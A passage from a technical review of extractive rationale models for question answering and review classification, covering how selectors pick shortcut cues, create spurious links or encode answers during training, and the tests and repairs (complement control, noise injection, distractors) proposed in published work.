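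Their experiments are consistent with this account. They trained Lei and colleagues' design five times on reviews with the correlations left in, changing only the random seed. When the model selected about a tenth of the text, precision for aroma averaged 61 per cent with a standard deviation of 29 points, so the runs ended with very different selections. In one review of a yellow beer with orange notes, the extractor for appearance selected remarks about taste and still correctly predicted a good rating.

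The same objective works well when the spurious correlations are weak. Bastings and colleagues used the reviews that Lei and colleagues had chosen for their lower correlations, and 98 per cent of the words their extractor selected as evidence about appearance came from the right sentences. But a selector can also create spurious correlations during training, even on clean data, so removing them from a dataset does not guarantee that it will select the right evidence.

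### Conditions that make a misleading selection more likely

The loss flattens once any text has made the correct answer likely. For a yes/no predictor, the gradient of −log p with respect to the predictor's raw output has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.10 at 0.90, and 0.01 at 0.99. Once S3 has raised the probability of "yes" to 0.90, the selector receives only a weak signal to look for S1 and S2. With a penalty of 0.05 per sentence, if the selected text already gives the answer a probability above 0.951, no additional sentence can reduce the loss enough to offset its penalty.

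Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this as diminishing returns. In a review that contains "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much", either clause shows that the review is positive, so finding the second adds little. To measure the effect, they took the human rationales for beer aroma, replaced some of the words with random words from the rest of the review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. Once more than about 60 per cent of the true rationale was present, loss fell and accuracy rose more slowly. This may be partly because the predictor had been trained on an extractor's incomplete selections.

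They then trained the selector on a different signal, the size of the predictor's internal representation of the selected text, which kept growing as they restored more of the rationale. Rationale F1 rose from 66.5 to 72.7 for beer appearance and from 35.6 to 39.8 for hotel cleanliness. This supports the idea that saturation was part of the problem, although the new signal may also have helped in other ways.

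A length penalty adds another difficulty when two sentences are useful only together. Suppose the question alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.62, and adding either S1 or S2 alone raises it to 0.65. Selecting nothing scores −0.478, while selecting S1 or S2 alone scores slightly worse, at −0.481, so a selector that changes one sentence at a time is not rewarded for starting with the real evidence. Random sampling will sometimes draw S1 and S2 together, but S3 alone, at −0.155, still scores higher than the pair.

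A model can select much less text than its developer intended. Paranjape and colleagues trained a comparison model with a penalty that applied only when the selection exceeded a target share of the passage. The model selected 4 per cent of the passage on BoolQ, where the target was 20 per cent, and 11 per cent on MultiRC, where the target was 25 per cent. Removing the length penalty did not improve token F1 on MultiRC, which was 20.8 without the penalty and 21.7 with it.

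If the predictor can answer from the question alone, training barely constrains which sentences the selector chooses. Paranjape and colleagues never mask the question, because they assume the predictor needs it. If p(y | z, q) is then about the same for every selection z, the answer term cannot rank them. Under a length penalty, the best selection is an empty one. If the selector must choose a fixed share of sentences, its choice depends on small accidental differences. Chen and Durrett's WikiHop model, which never read the documents, shows that a predictor can sometimes do well this way. Paranjape and colleagues report no question-only score, so it is unclear how much this affected their results.

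### The information-bottleneck extractor

Paranjape and colleagues' extractor is a standard example of answer-only training for question answering. It is based on the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing an input x into a representation z that keeps what is useful for predicting y and discards the rest. The method minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; y), where β sets the balance between the two aims. Neither quantity is practical to compute for long texts, so Paranjape and colleagues derive a loss that they can train on, in which the weight β moves to the other term:

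loss = E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ KL(p(mⱼ | x) ‖ r(mⱼ))

Here m is the selector's mask, with one entry mⱼ per sentence. The expression m ⊙ x is the passage with the other sentences masked out, and E is the average over masks drawn from the selector. The first term is the answer loss from the derivation above. The second compares the selector's probability for each sentence with the *sparsity prior* r, a fixed probability π of keeping any sentence. If the selector keeps a sentence with probability θ, the cost for that sentence is:

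KL = θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

The penalty is zero when θ equals π, the target share of the text, and grows as θ moves away from π in either direction. Paranjape and colleagues get short rationales by setting π below 0.5. The penalty alone does not shorten the selection, because a mask that always keeps everything also carries no information about the passage.

For the ferry passage with π = 0.25, the penalty is 1.39 for keeping a sentence with certainty and 0.29 for dropping it with certainty. With β = 1, the value used in the experiments, each extra sentence therefore adds 1.10 to the penalty instead of 0.05, and S3's lead over S1 and S2 grows from 0.07 to 1.12. The selector can reduce these penalties by staying less certain. But π is the same for every sentence, so the prior influences how much text the selector keeps without helping it identify the evidence.

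The selector and predictor both start from BERT. The selector represents each sentence by its first and last tokens and uses them to compute a probability of keeping it. During training, a smooth approximation replaces the random choice to keep or drop each sentence, so ordinary gradients can reach the selector. Paranjape and colleagues found this more stable than Lei and colleagues' sampling method. At test time, the model keeps the sentences with the highest probabilities until it reaches the share π.

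They tested it on six datasets. Five are the ERASER versions of FEVER, MultiRC, BoolQ, Movies and Evidence Inference, and the sixth is the beer review data. In Movies, the model predicts whether a film review is positive. In Evidence Inference, it predicts whether a medical treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome reported in a scientific article. The table gives results for the five ERASER tasks. "Whole" means a model that reads the full input, "none" means training without human rationales, and "25%" means training with human rationales for a quarter of the examples.

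| Dataset | π | Token F1: whole | Token F1: none | Token F1: 25% | Answer score: whole | Answer score: none | Answer score: 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.20 | 33.7 | 42.7 | 63.9 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| MultiRC | 0.25 | 29.1 | 24.9 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Movies | 0.40 | 35.1 | 27.5 | 28.2 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 |
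| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 |

Without human rationales, the extractor answers BoolQ questions almost as well as the model that reads the full input, but its selections match the annotators' only one point better than selecting the full input would. Its selections match better on the beer reviews, with a token F1 of 53.1, compared with 38.4 for selecting the whole review.

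The objective is only partly responsible for the low scores. BoolQ and Evidence Inference documents are too long for BERT, so Paranjape and colleagues chose one stretch of each document based on its word overlap with the question. For Evidence Inference, only 51.8 per cent of these stretches contained any marked evidence.

In *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) reran the extractor and scored it by whole sentences. Without human rationales, F1 was 38.9 on FEVER, 23.1 on MultiRC and 10.3 on BoolQ, in line with the original results. With human rationales for a quarter of the examples, F1 rose to 52.7 on MultiRC but only to 11.4 on BoolQ, and it fell slightly to 38.4 on FEVER. The large gain that Paranjape and colleagues reported on FEVER is therefore uncertain.

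Yeo and colleagues also trained a selector on all the human rationales, and it scored 83.4 on FEVER, 64.1 on MultiRC and 76.0 on BoolQ. A small network can evidently find these sentences when it is trained to, which suggests that the answer-only objective limited the scores more than the size of the model did. On BoolQ, Yeo and colleagues also blame the sparsity prior, because the length of the marked evidence varies widely and a single target share fits it poorly.

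The extractor answered that a document supported the false claim that unforced labour is a reason for human trafficking, probably because the document mentions forced labour. It also judged a negative review of a film sequel to be positive, based on sentences that praised the original film and mentioned the sequel's good press. Paranjape and colleagues conclude that such methods struggle when a text contains spurious or limited evidence for both answers.

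### When the cue disappears

Selecting S3 leads to the correct answer and accurately shows which text the predictor received, but the prediction depends on the word "officially". If the writer had left that word out of the ferry passage, the answer would still be yes, but the predictor's probability for "yes" might fall from 0.90 to 0.62, the probability it gives from the question alone. S1 and S2 would still be in the passage, but the selector has learned to pass S3 to the predictor instead.

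Chang and colleagues tested this by adding a comma or a full stop at the beginning of each sentence in a set of film reviews. In the training data, the comma went with positive reviews and the full stop with negative ones in 80 per cent of cases overall. In the validation data, the punctuation carried no information. In the test data, the link was mostly reversed, holding in only 20 per cent of cases.

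The standard answer-only extractor selected the added punctuation in 78 per cent of the test reviews. Its accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the validation data and 72.3 on the test data. Chang and colleagues' method, which penalises selections whose link to the answer differs between parts of the training data, never selected the punctuation and scored 86.7 and 87.1. Relying on the punctuation therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the validation data, where the cue was uninformative, and by about 15 on the test data, where it was reversed. A model that used only the punctuation would have scored about 20 per cent on the test data, so the standard extractor must also have used the words of the reviews. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because it was given the group each training review belonged to, and the strength of the cue differed between the two groups.

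Chang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, selecting only the cause gives the lowest loss in the worst case. The main assumption is that the link between the cause and the answer stays the same everywhere, while all other links may change without limit. If future passages were certain to contain the same cues as the training data, selecting only the cause would not improve accuracy, and a shortcut might even score higher.

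Two extractors can also be about equally accurate when one selects much worse evidence. For their second experiment, Chang and colleagues trained on beer reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were strongly correlated, and validated on reviews in which they were less correlated. When ten words were selected for appearance, the standard extractor reached 75.2 per cent accuracy and their own method 75.7. But only 14 per cent of the words the standard extractor selected were in passages that annotators had marked as being about appearance, compared with 50 per cent for the other method. Someone reading the standard extractor's selections to learn why a beer had scored well for appearance would mostly have read about something else.

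## Correlations that the selector creates during training

A selector can learn to select meaningless text as evidence even when that text has no link to the answer in the dataset. This resembles a dataset shortcut, but cleaning the data won't remove it because the selector and predictor create the link during training. Most experiments on this problem classify the sentiment of beer, hotel or film reviews and involve no question. The main exceptions are results for noise injection on MultiRC and FEVER, and one for complement control on matching similar questions.

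### A false link in clean data

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) begin with a pattern T that is independent of the answer y, so P(y | T) = P(y). A full stop is usually such a pattern, since nearly every passage contains one. But the predictor sees only the text z that a particular selector g passes on, so it learns P(y | z, g) instead of P(y | z), and the two can differ.

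Suppose there are 100 passages with the answer "yes" and 100 with "no", all containing full stops. Early in training, the selector happens to pass on a full stop from 60 of the "yes" passages and 40 of the "no" passages. Since 60 per cent of the full stops the predictor receives come from "yes" passages, it starts to favour "yes" when it sees one. The selector reads the whole passage and can work out the likely answer, so it can then lower the loss by choosing full stops from "yes" passages more often, which strengthens the link. In one beer review, Lei and colleagues' design selected a single full stop and correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance, though Liu and colleagues say they hand-picked this example.

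One experiment tested how easily a predictor learns from uninformative text. A selector was trained only to keep about 10 per cent of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews for aroma, close to a predictor trained on the full text. The full-text predictor was about 58 per cent accurate on the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real sentiment. The predictor trained on fragments also did poorly on validation reviews.

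This result shows that a predictor can fit noise, but not that a selector created the link, because this selector had no information about the labels. Memorising the training fragments would produce the same outcome. The 58 per cent figure may also be too low, since the full-text predictor had never seen fragments. The attack experiment is more direct evidence.

The attack adds a second selector, the attacker, which chooses text that makes the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as positive, the attacker can get a positive prediction for a negative review by selecting a full stop from it. But if the predictor relies on real praise, a thoroughly negative review contains none for the attacker to select. For two classes, the attacker minimises H(1 − y, f(z_A)), where y is the true label, z_A is the text the attacker chooses, f is the predictor and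 H is the cross-entropy. On the beer reviews, the attack succeeded very often against the standard design.

To repair the fault, Liu and colleagues add an instruction to the predictor's training, which tells it to treat the attacker's text as uninformative:

predictor loss = H(y, f(z)) + H([0.5, 0.5], f(z_A))

Training alternates between this step, which also updates the selector through the first term, and a step that updates only the attacker. With the instruction, the attack success rate fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance.

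One objection is that a negative review may contain real praise, and the instruction would teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues answer this with a calculation. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a given positive phrase and P₂ the share of negative reviews that contain it. If the selector takes the phrase from the positive reviews and the attacker takes it from the negative ones, the predictor's probability of "positive" for that phrase settles at 1 − P₂/(2P₁ + 2P₂). This is at least 0.75 as long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

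The same formula gives 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every review, so under these assumptions the instruction weakens the false link without removing it. But a phrase that never occurs in negative reviews can reach 1, which creates an incentive during training to select that phrase instead.

The table shows results when the extractors selected about a tenth of each review.

| Reviews | Rationale F1: standard | Rationale F1: with attack and instruction | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: with attack and instruction |
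|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 82.9 | 86.3 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 96.0 | 96.5 |

For hotel service, F1 rose by nearly 14 points while accuracy fell slightly. F1 also rose in all six beer settings with longer selections, by 0.9 to 7.6 points. These text experiments used one random seed, which is a weakness because such extractors can vary a lot between runs.

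Lei and colleagues' selection of beer reviews weakened the correlations between aspects but did not remove them. Liu and colleagues note that the attacker may select a remark about taste when the task is to judge appearance, and the instruction then trains the predictor to ignore that remark. Some of the gain may therefore come from suppressing correlations already in the dataset.

### Interlocking

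Training can also lock in a poor selection that does contain some real evidence. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking. Their example is a text with two sentences, X₁ and X₂, of which X₁ is more informative. If the selector starts by always choosing X₂, the predictor learns to answer from X₂ and never sees X₁. When the selector later tries X₁, the predictor handles it badly and the loss rises, so training pushes the selector back to X₂. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with invented losses:

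| | Predictor fitted to X₁ | Predictor fitted to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Selector chooses X₁ | 1 | 10 |
| Selector chooses X₂ | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1. But once both networks have settled on X₂, with a loss of 2, changing only the selector raises the loss to 10 and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

Retraining the predictor after every change to the selector would not solve this. Let π be the probability that the selector chooses X₁. The average loss is 20 − 19π with the predictor fitted to X₁, and 2 + 8π with the one fitted to X₂. The second loss is lower when π is below 2/3, and it falls as π falls. Even a selector that chooses the better sentence, X₁, half the time will therefore drift towards X₂.

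Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any fixed predictor, the loss is a straight line in π. The lowest loss across predictors at each value of π therefore forms a concave curve, which bends downwards at both ends. Its low points are at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice, and one of them can be the wrong choice.

To address this problem, A2R adds a second predictor that reads every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it can still learn from sentences that the selector rarely chooses. Training adjusts the selector to lower the second predictor's loss and to keep the two predictors' outputs close. A2R drops the second predictor at test time, so unselected sentences still cannot affect the answer.

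To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained the whole system to judge aroma or palate. The opening sentence contained the marked evidence in at most 0.5 per cent of test reviews.

| Aspect and number of initial training passes | Opening sentence selected: standard | Opening sentence selected: A2R | Rationale F1: standard | Rationale F1: A2R |
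|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 14.5% | 10.4% | 61.5 | 69.2 |
| Aroma, 20 | 80.5% | 41.5% | 11.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 | 63.9% | 27.5% | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 20 | 100.0% | 97.0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the standard design still predicted 75.6 per cent of the ratings correctly. A2R also failed there, as did a version that trained the selector only through the second predictor, even though that version should not interlock in theory. Yu and colleagues suspect that the initial training left the predictor with gradients too small to learn from.

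A dataset shortcut can also start interlocking between the selector and predictor. In one experiment, punctuation added to the opening sentence of each review matched the aroma rating 80 per cent of the time. The standard design selected that sentence in 99.9 per cent of test reviews, compared with 29.8 per cent for A2R. On unaltered reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made almost no difference for appearance, where no severe interlocking had been seen.

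A simpler repair is to use a predictor that cannot adapt to the selector. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, train such a predictor on the full text, freeze it, and reward the selector only when both this predictor and the usual one can answer from the selected text. On beer palate, F1 was 66.6, compared with 58.0 for A2R. With BERT, the standard design predicted the appearance rating correctly in 92.1 per cent of reviews but had an F1 of only 20.5. Adding the frozen predictor raised F1 to 72.8, while accuracy fell to 89.9 per cent. A frozen predictor cannot correct a dataset shortcut, though. If "officially" usually accompanies "yes" in the ferry data, the frozen predictor will have learned this too and will be able to answer from S3.

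### Encoding the answer in the selection

A selector that predicts the answer can encode it in its choice of text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that keeps only the first word of a text for one class and only the last word for the other. The predictor can then answer from the word's position without using its meaning. In the ferry example, the selector could choose S1 whenever the answer is yes and S3 whenever it is no.

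Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that the usual objective can reward this. The best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and every extra feature adds to the penalty. In their experiments with images of handwritten digits, one system selected a single pixel from each image, and its predictor identified 96.0 per cent of the digits. A separate predictor trained on random sets of pixels identified 11.4 per cent from the same selections, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance.

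Jethani and colleagues found a related fault that matters for multi-hop questions: a selector can omit evidence that determines which other evidence is relevant. In their medical example, a blood test shows whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray would be more useful. The selector can use the blood test to choose the scan, then pass only the scan to the predictor. In artificial data with this structure, systems that trained the selector and predictor together selected the deciding feature in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases. When they trained the predictor on random selections instead, the selector included that feature every time. For the HotpotQA question about the Congolese reserve, a selector could use one article to identify the bonobo and then pass on only the sentence with its former name. The answer would be right, but a reader could not check why the bonobo was the relevant animal.

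*Complement control* discourages encoding by checking the text left out. Yu, Chang and colleagues add a complement predictor, which tries to answer from the unselected words. The selector pays a penalty unless the selected text is clearly more useful:

penalty = max(L_selected − L_unselected + h, 0)

L_selected and L_unselected are the losses of the predictors that read the selected and unselected text, and h is the required gap between them. If the losses are 0.2 and 0.3 and h is 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4. A selector that encodes the answer in a full stop leaves the real evidence in the unselected text, where the complement predictor can use it, so the gap is small and the penalty is high.

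One test used a selector that received the answer predicted by a full-text classifier, which made it easier to encode that answer in the choice of words. With about 10 per cent of each beer review selected, accuracy for appearance was 87.1 per cent, compared with 82.1 per cent for the standard design, but the share of selected words that annotators had also marked fell from 86.1 to 68.4 per cent. Adding complement control raised that share to 85.7 per cent, with accuracy at 86.2 per cent.

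The experiment closest to question answering used AskUbuntu, where the model decides whether two questions about the Ubuntu operating system are related. The score is mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks related questions. The standard design scored 43.6 from the selected text, while a predictor given the unselected text scored 47.8, so the selector had left out the more useful part. With complement control, the selected text scored 48.6 and the unselected text 46.1. The unselected text remained almost as useful, partly because these questions contain many informative words.

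Complement control can make an inherited shortcut worse. If "officially" predicts "yes" throughout the dataset, leaving S3 out gives the complement predictor a useful cue, so the penalty pushes the selector to include S3. Something similar may have happened when *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* used the method to classify relations between two words. For "software" and "company", the selector also chose "working", which the paper suggests may reflect dataset bias.

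### Noise injection

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, disrupt such codes by randomly replacing some of the selected words during training. They mostly replace words with low TF-IDF scores. A word scores high if it is frequent in one document but rare in others, so common words are the most likely to be replaced and the predictor cannot rely on them as a signal. They stop replacing words at test time.

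The results are averages over five random seeds for a BERT version of A2R with added noise. F1 is calculated per sentence for the first two datasets and per token for film reviews.

| Dataset | Rationale F1: no noise | Rationale F1: noise | Accuracy: no noise | Accuracy: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 19.3 | 23.8 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| FEVER | 36.7 | 39.5 | 82.1 | 78.2 |
| ERASER film reviews | 36.4 | 38.6 | 84.0 | 85.7 |

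The gains on MultiRC and FEVER are statistically significant but small. Yeo and colleagues' rerun of the information-bottleneck extractor scored about the same without noise, and their selector trained on human rationales scored far higher. The setups differ, but codes based on common words seem unlikely to explain most of the poor selections on these datasets.

On a larger set of film reviews, noise raised F1 from 27.6 to 33.3 when training adjusted all of the selector's BERT weights, but only from 30.0 to 30.5 when those weights were fixed. This is consistent with the idea that more flexible selectors are better at developing codes.

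The best noise level was 0.3 for MultiRC but only 0.05 for FEVER. Storek and colleagues do not settle why. One possibility is that claims often depend on common words such as "not", which the method is likely to replace. Replacing words also doesn't hide which sentence the selector chose, so the selector could still use position as a code.

### Adding a question

When the input includes a question q, a cue T is meaningless if it adds no information about the answer y beyond what the question provides, so P(y | T, q) = P(y | q). Because the question alone may be enough to predict the answer, any test of the selection also needs a question-only baseline.

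The attack should apply fairly directly to yes/no questions and claim checking, where the wrong answer is easy to define. In an answer-span task, the attacker would have to choose a specific wrong answer to target, and the passage may contain several plausible ones.

The selector can also pass the answer span to the predictor without using a code. If it has already solved the question, it can select only the sentence containing the answer, which leaves the predictor few other phrases of the right type to copy. That sentence looks relevant because it contains the answer, even if the sentences that establish the answer are missing. Complement control may help little here, because without the answer, the unselected text is less useful to the complement predictor even when it contains the rest of the evidence.

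### Finding the cause

A developer who sees an extractor repeatedly select a suspicious sentence or phrase can narrow down the cause with three checks:

1. **Compare with a predictor trained on full passages.** Give this predictor the selected text and the question. If it cannot answer but the system's own predictor can, the two parts of the system may have developed a code. Also give the system's own predictor the full passage. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this with hotel reviews and found that a predictor that did well on selected text recognised only 1 per cent of the positive reviews for service when it read them in full.
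2. **Train a new predictor on random selections.** Keep the question intact and choose the sentences without regard to the answer. This avoids penalising a selection merely for being short, which the full-text predictor might do. Training on the selector's own output would not work, because the new predictor could learn the same code.
3. **Look for the cue in the complete passages.** Compare how often each answer occurs with and without the cue, among similar questions. If a phrase accompanies "yes" in 95 per cent of selections but makes no difference in the complete passages, the selector created the link.

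Jethani and colleagues keep each feature with a probability of one half in the second check. This suits the three-sentence ferry passage, but in a 25-sentence passage it would produce a two-sentence selection only about once in 110,000 draws. Varying the share of sentences kept is better, because the new predictor then trains on selections as short as those it will evaluate. To detect interlocking, the developer can also give this predictor other selections of the same length. If it consistently assigns the correct answer a higher probability with some of these than with the system's own selection, the system may have locked in a poor one.

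| Likely cause | Independent predictors, given the selection | Cue in the complete passages | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset shortcut | Give the same answer | Predicts the answer | Change the data or the objective |
| Link or code created in training | Do little better than with the question alone | Does not predict the answer | Attack and instruction, complement control, or a predictor trained on random selections |
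| Interlocking | Do better with other sentences | May predict the answer weakly | A2R or a frozen full-text predictor |

A failure on the second check is stronger evidence than a pass. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built selections that deliberately encoded a predicted label and evaluated them with a predictor trained on random selections. On film reviews, selections of ten tokens scored 83.7 per cent, above the cutoff meant to expose encoding. If a suspicious selection passes, the developer still has to read it and check whether it supports the answer.

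## Testing whether selected evidence follows a shortcut

After training an extractor, a developer needs to know whether the sentences it selects support its answers or only accompany them. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. The first need only the trained model and some annotated passages, while later tests need edited passages, the model's gradients, retraining or human judges. Most published scores come from 2020–2024 models, usually built on BERT, and current systems would score differently.

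### Rationale F1 beside answer accuracy

If a dataset has human rationales, the easiest test is to compare the model's answer accuracy with how closely its selected text matches those rationales. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) trained Paranjape and colleagues' information-bottleneck extractor on FEVER. It classified 87.8 per cent of the claims correctly, but its rationale F1 was only 36.9. So in many cases the extractor classified the claim correctly while selecting text that annotators hadn't marked, or missing text that they had.

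This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because annotators may mark only one of several valid selections. Suppose the ferry passage had a fourth sentence: "After the ice of 1962, the boats never ran in winter again." It would support the answer about as well as S1 and S2. If the annotators had marked only S1 and S2, a model that selected only the new sentence would have an F1 of 0, the same as a model that selected only S3.

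When a model answers correctly but selects text that doesn't overlap with the human rationale, either the annotations are incomplete or the model is using a shortcut. To find out which, the developer can take a sample of perhaps 100 such questions and show each question and its selected text to someone who hasn't seen the passage. If that person can usually work out the answer, the annotations were incomplete. If not, the model is using a cue, a code or the question itself.

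### Isolating and deleting the rationale

Two other tests need no annotations. ERASER's sufficiency measure isolates the rationale, and its comprehensiveness measure deletes it. Suppose a model that reads the whole ferry passage gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 whenever the text contains "officially" and 0.62 whenever it doesn't. The two possible rationales then score as follows:

| Rationale | Fall in probability when isolated | Fall in probability when deleted |
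|---|---|---|
| S3 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| S1, S2 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

A good score is a small fall in the first column and a large one in the second. S3 therefore passes both tests, while the real evidence fails both. The tests can only detect a rationale that the model did not rely on, so a model that relies on a shortcut and selects it as its rationale will pass.

Deletion is also harder to interpret when a system has a selector, because the selector chooses again from the remaining text. If it picks S1 and S2 after S3 is deleted and the answer is still yes, S3 looks unnecessary, even though the first answer depended entirely on it.

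Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) found a further problem with answer-span tasks when they studied SQuAD in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*. They ranked the words of each passage with integrated gradients, a method that estimates a word's contribution by averaging the model's gradients as the input changes from blank to the real text. They deleted words from the top of the ranking until the answer changed, and treated the deleted words as the rationale. BERT's answers changed after an average of 7 per cent of the passage was deleted, compared with 16 to 22 per cent for three older networks. Under the definition they used, a model is more explainable if its rationale is smaller, so BERT ranked as the most explainable.

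People also marked the important words for a sample of 500 questions. About 95 per cent of the words in BERT's rationales were also in the human rationales, but BERT's rationales contained only 17 per cent of the words that people had marked. When the answer itself was excluded, these figures fell to 23 and 5 per cent. For a question about what Marie Curie was the first woman to receive, BERT's whole rationale was the answer, "Nobel Prize". Deleting the answer from a passage forces an answer-span model to change its answer regardless of how it found it, so a deletion test for this format should leave the answer in place and delete only the text around it.

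### Checking whether the selection entails the answer

An automatic check can come closer to testing whether the selected text establishes the answer, which is what a reader wants to know. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that adds bracketed notes to a passage, explaining what "he" or "the painting" refers to. The system then selects a stretch of the annotated passage and answers from that stretch alone. A separate natural language inference model judged whether each selection entailed that the system's answer to the question was correct.

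On SQuAD, 81 per cent of the selections passed, compared with 64 per cent on QuoRef, whose questions depend on working out who or what a phrase refers to. When Eisenstein and colleagues shuffled the selections between questions, fewer than 1 per cent passed, so the inference model wasn't approving just any fluent text.

A check like this could catch S3, though S3 is harder to catch than a shuffled sentence because it is about the right event. The check may also reject good evidence. S1 and S2 don't explicitly state that ice ended the ferry service, so a strict inference model might reject them. The developer can first run the human rationales through the same model to get a realistic pass rate for comparison. Inference models can also have shortcuts, as Ravuru and Srivastava's tests showed.

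Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether the predictor was answering from memory. They replaced names in SQuAD passages and answers with others of the same broad type, for example changing Winston Churchill to Patti Smith. F1 fell by only 3 to 4 points, so the predictor was mostly using the text it received. Some of the drop may be due to sentences that no longer read properly.

### Inserting a distractor sentence

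Distractor sentences can reveal when an ordinary question-answering model relies on word matching. With an extractor, the developer can also see whether it selects the distractor. Chen and colleagues tested this on five tasks: FEVER, MultiRC, SQuAD, beer reviews rated for appearance, and hotel reviews rated for cleanliness. The extractors selected sentences in the first three tasks and individual words in the reviews.

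They inserted three kinds of text, always at test time only:

- a random string of words from the task's vocabulary
- a random sentence from Wikipedia
- a distractor written for the example.

For FEVER, they made the distractor by changing words in the claim, turning "Jennifer Lopez was married" into "Jason Bourne was unmarried." For MultiRC, they altered the question and the answer option similarly, and for SQuAD they used Jia and Liang's sentences. The reviews have no question to alter, so they added a sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review.

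They compared two extractors, the information-bottleneck extractor and SPECTRA, with a BERT model that reads the full text. SPECTRA finds the best selection within a fixed budget instead of sampling. For the first three tasks, they also trained the full-text model and the information-bottleneck extractor with marked evidence. SQuAD has no human rationales, so they used the sentence containing the answer as evidence.

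Random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points, so a developer who tested with irrelevant text alone would have found little wrong. The distractors lowered scores much more. The table gives scores before and after distractors were inserted, averaged over insertion at the start and at the end of the passage. Scores are accuracy, except for SQuAD, which uses answer F1.

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
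|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Information bottleneck | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| SPECTRA | 84.0 → 76.5 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Full text, marked evidence | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Information bottleneck, marked evidence | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust. The two extractors trained without marked evidence do lose fewer points than the full-text model on all three tasks, but they also start with lower scores. After insertion, all five models score within a point of one another on MultiRC, and the full-text model still scores highest on SQuAD. The information-bottleneck extractor ends up clearly ahead of the full-text model only on FEVER.

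The models' selections on FEVER explain the lost points. The figures are for distractors placed at the start of the passage, and "marked" means the model was trained with marked evidence.

| Text selected | Share of examples: unmarked | Accuracy: unmarked | Share of examples: marked | Accuracy: marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale without the distractor | 32% | 91.1 | 11% | 92.4 |
| Both | 34% | 83.3 | 77% | 85.5 |
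| Distractor without the human rationale | 22% | 73.6 | 12% | 74.1 |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7 | 0.4% | 68.0 |

Without marked evidence, the extractor selected the human rationale in 66 per cent of examples and the distractor in 56 per cent. It kept about 40 per cent of the sentences, so it selected the distractor more often than random choice would have. Accuracy was 17.5 points higher when the extractor picked only the human rationale than when it picked only the distractor. Some of that difference may arise because the distractor is easier to avoid in easier examples.

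The last row is relevant to the first test in this section. When the extractor selected neither the human rationale nor the distractor, it was still right 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent for always giving the more common verdict. Accuracy alone can't show whether it found valid evidence that nobody had marked or answered from the claim's wording or another cue.

With marked evidence, the selector chose the human rationale more often, in 88 per cent of examples, but it chose the distractor just as often. On MultiRC, marked evidence raised rationale F1 on unaltered passages from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the share of distractors selected from 36 to 59 per cent, even though the selector kept only about a fifth of the sentences. This is probably because marked evidence often shares words with the question, and the distractors are built to do the same. A selector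 that mostly matches wording could therefore still achieve a high rationale F1 on ordinary passages.

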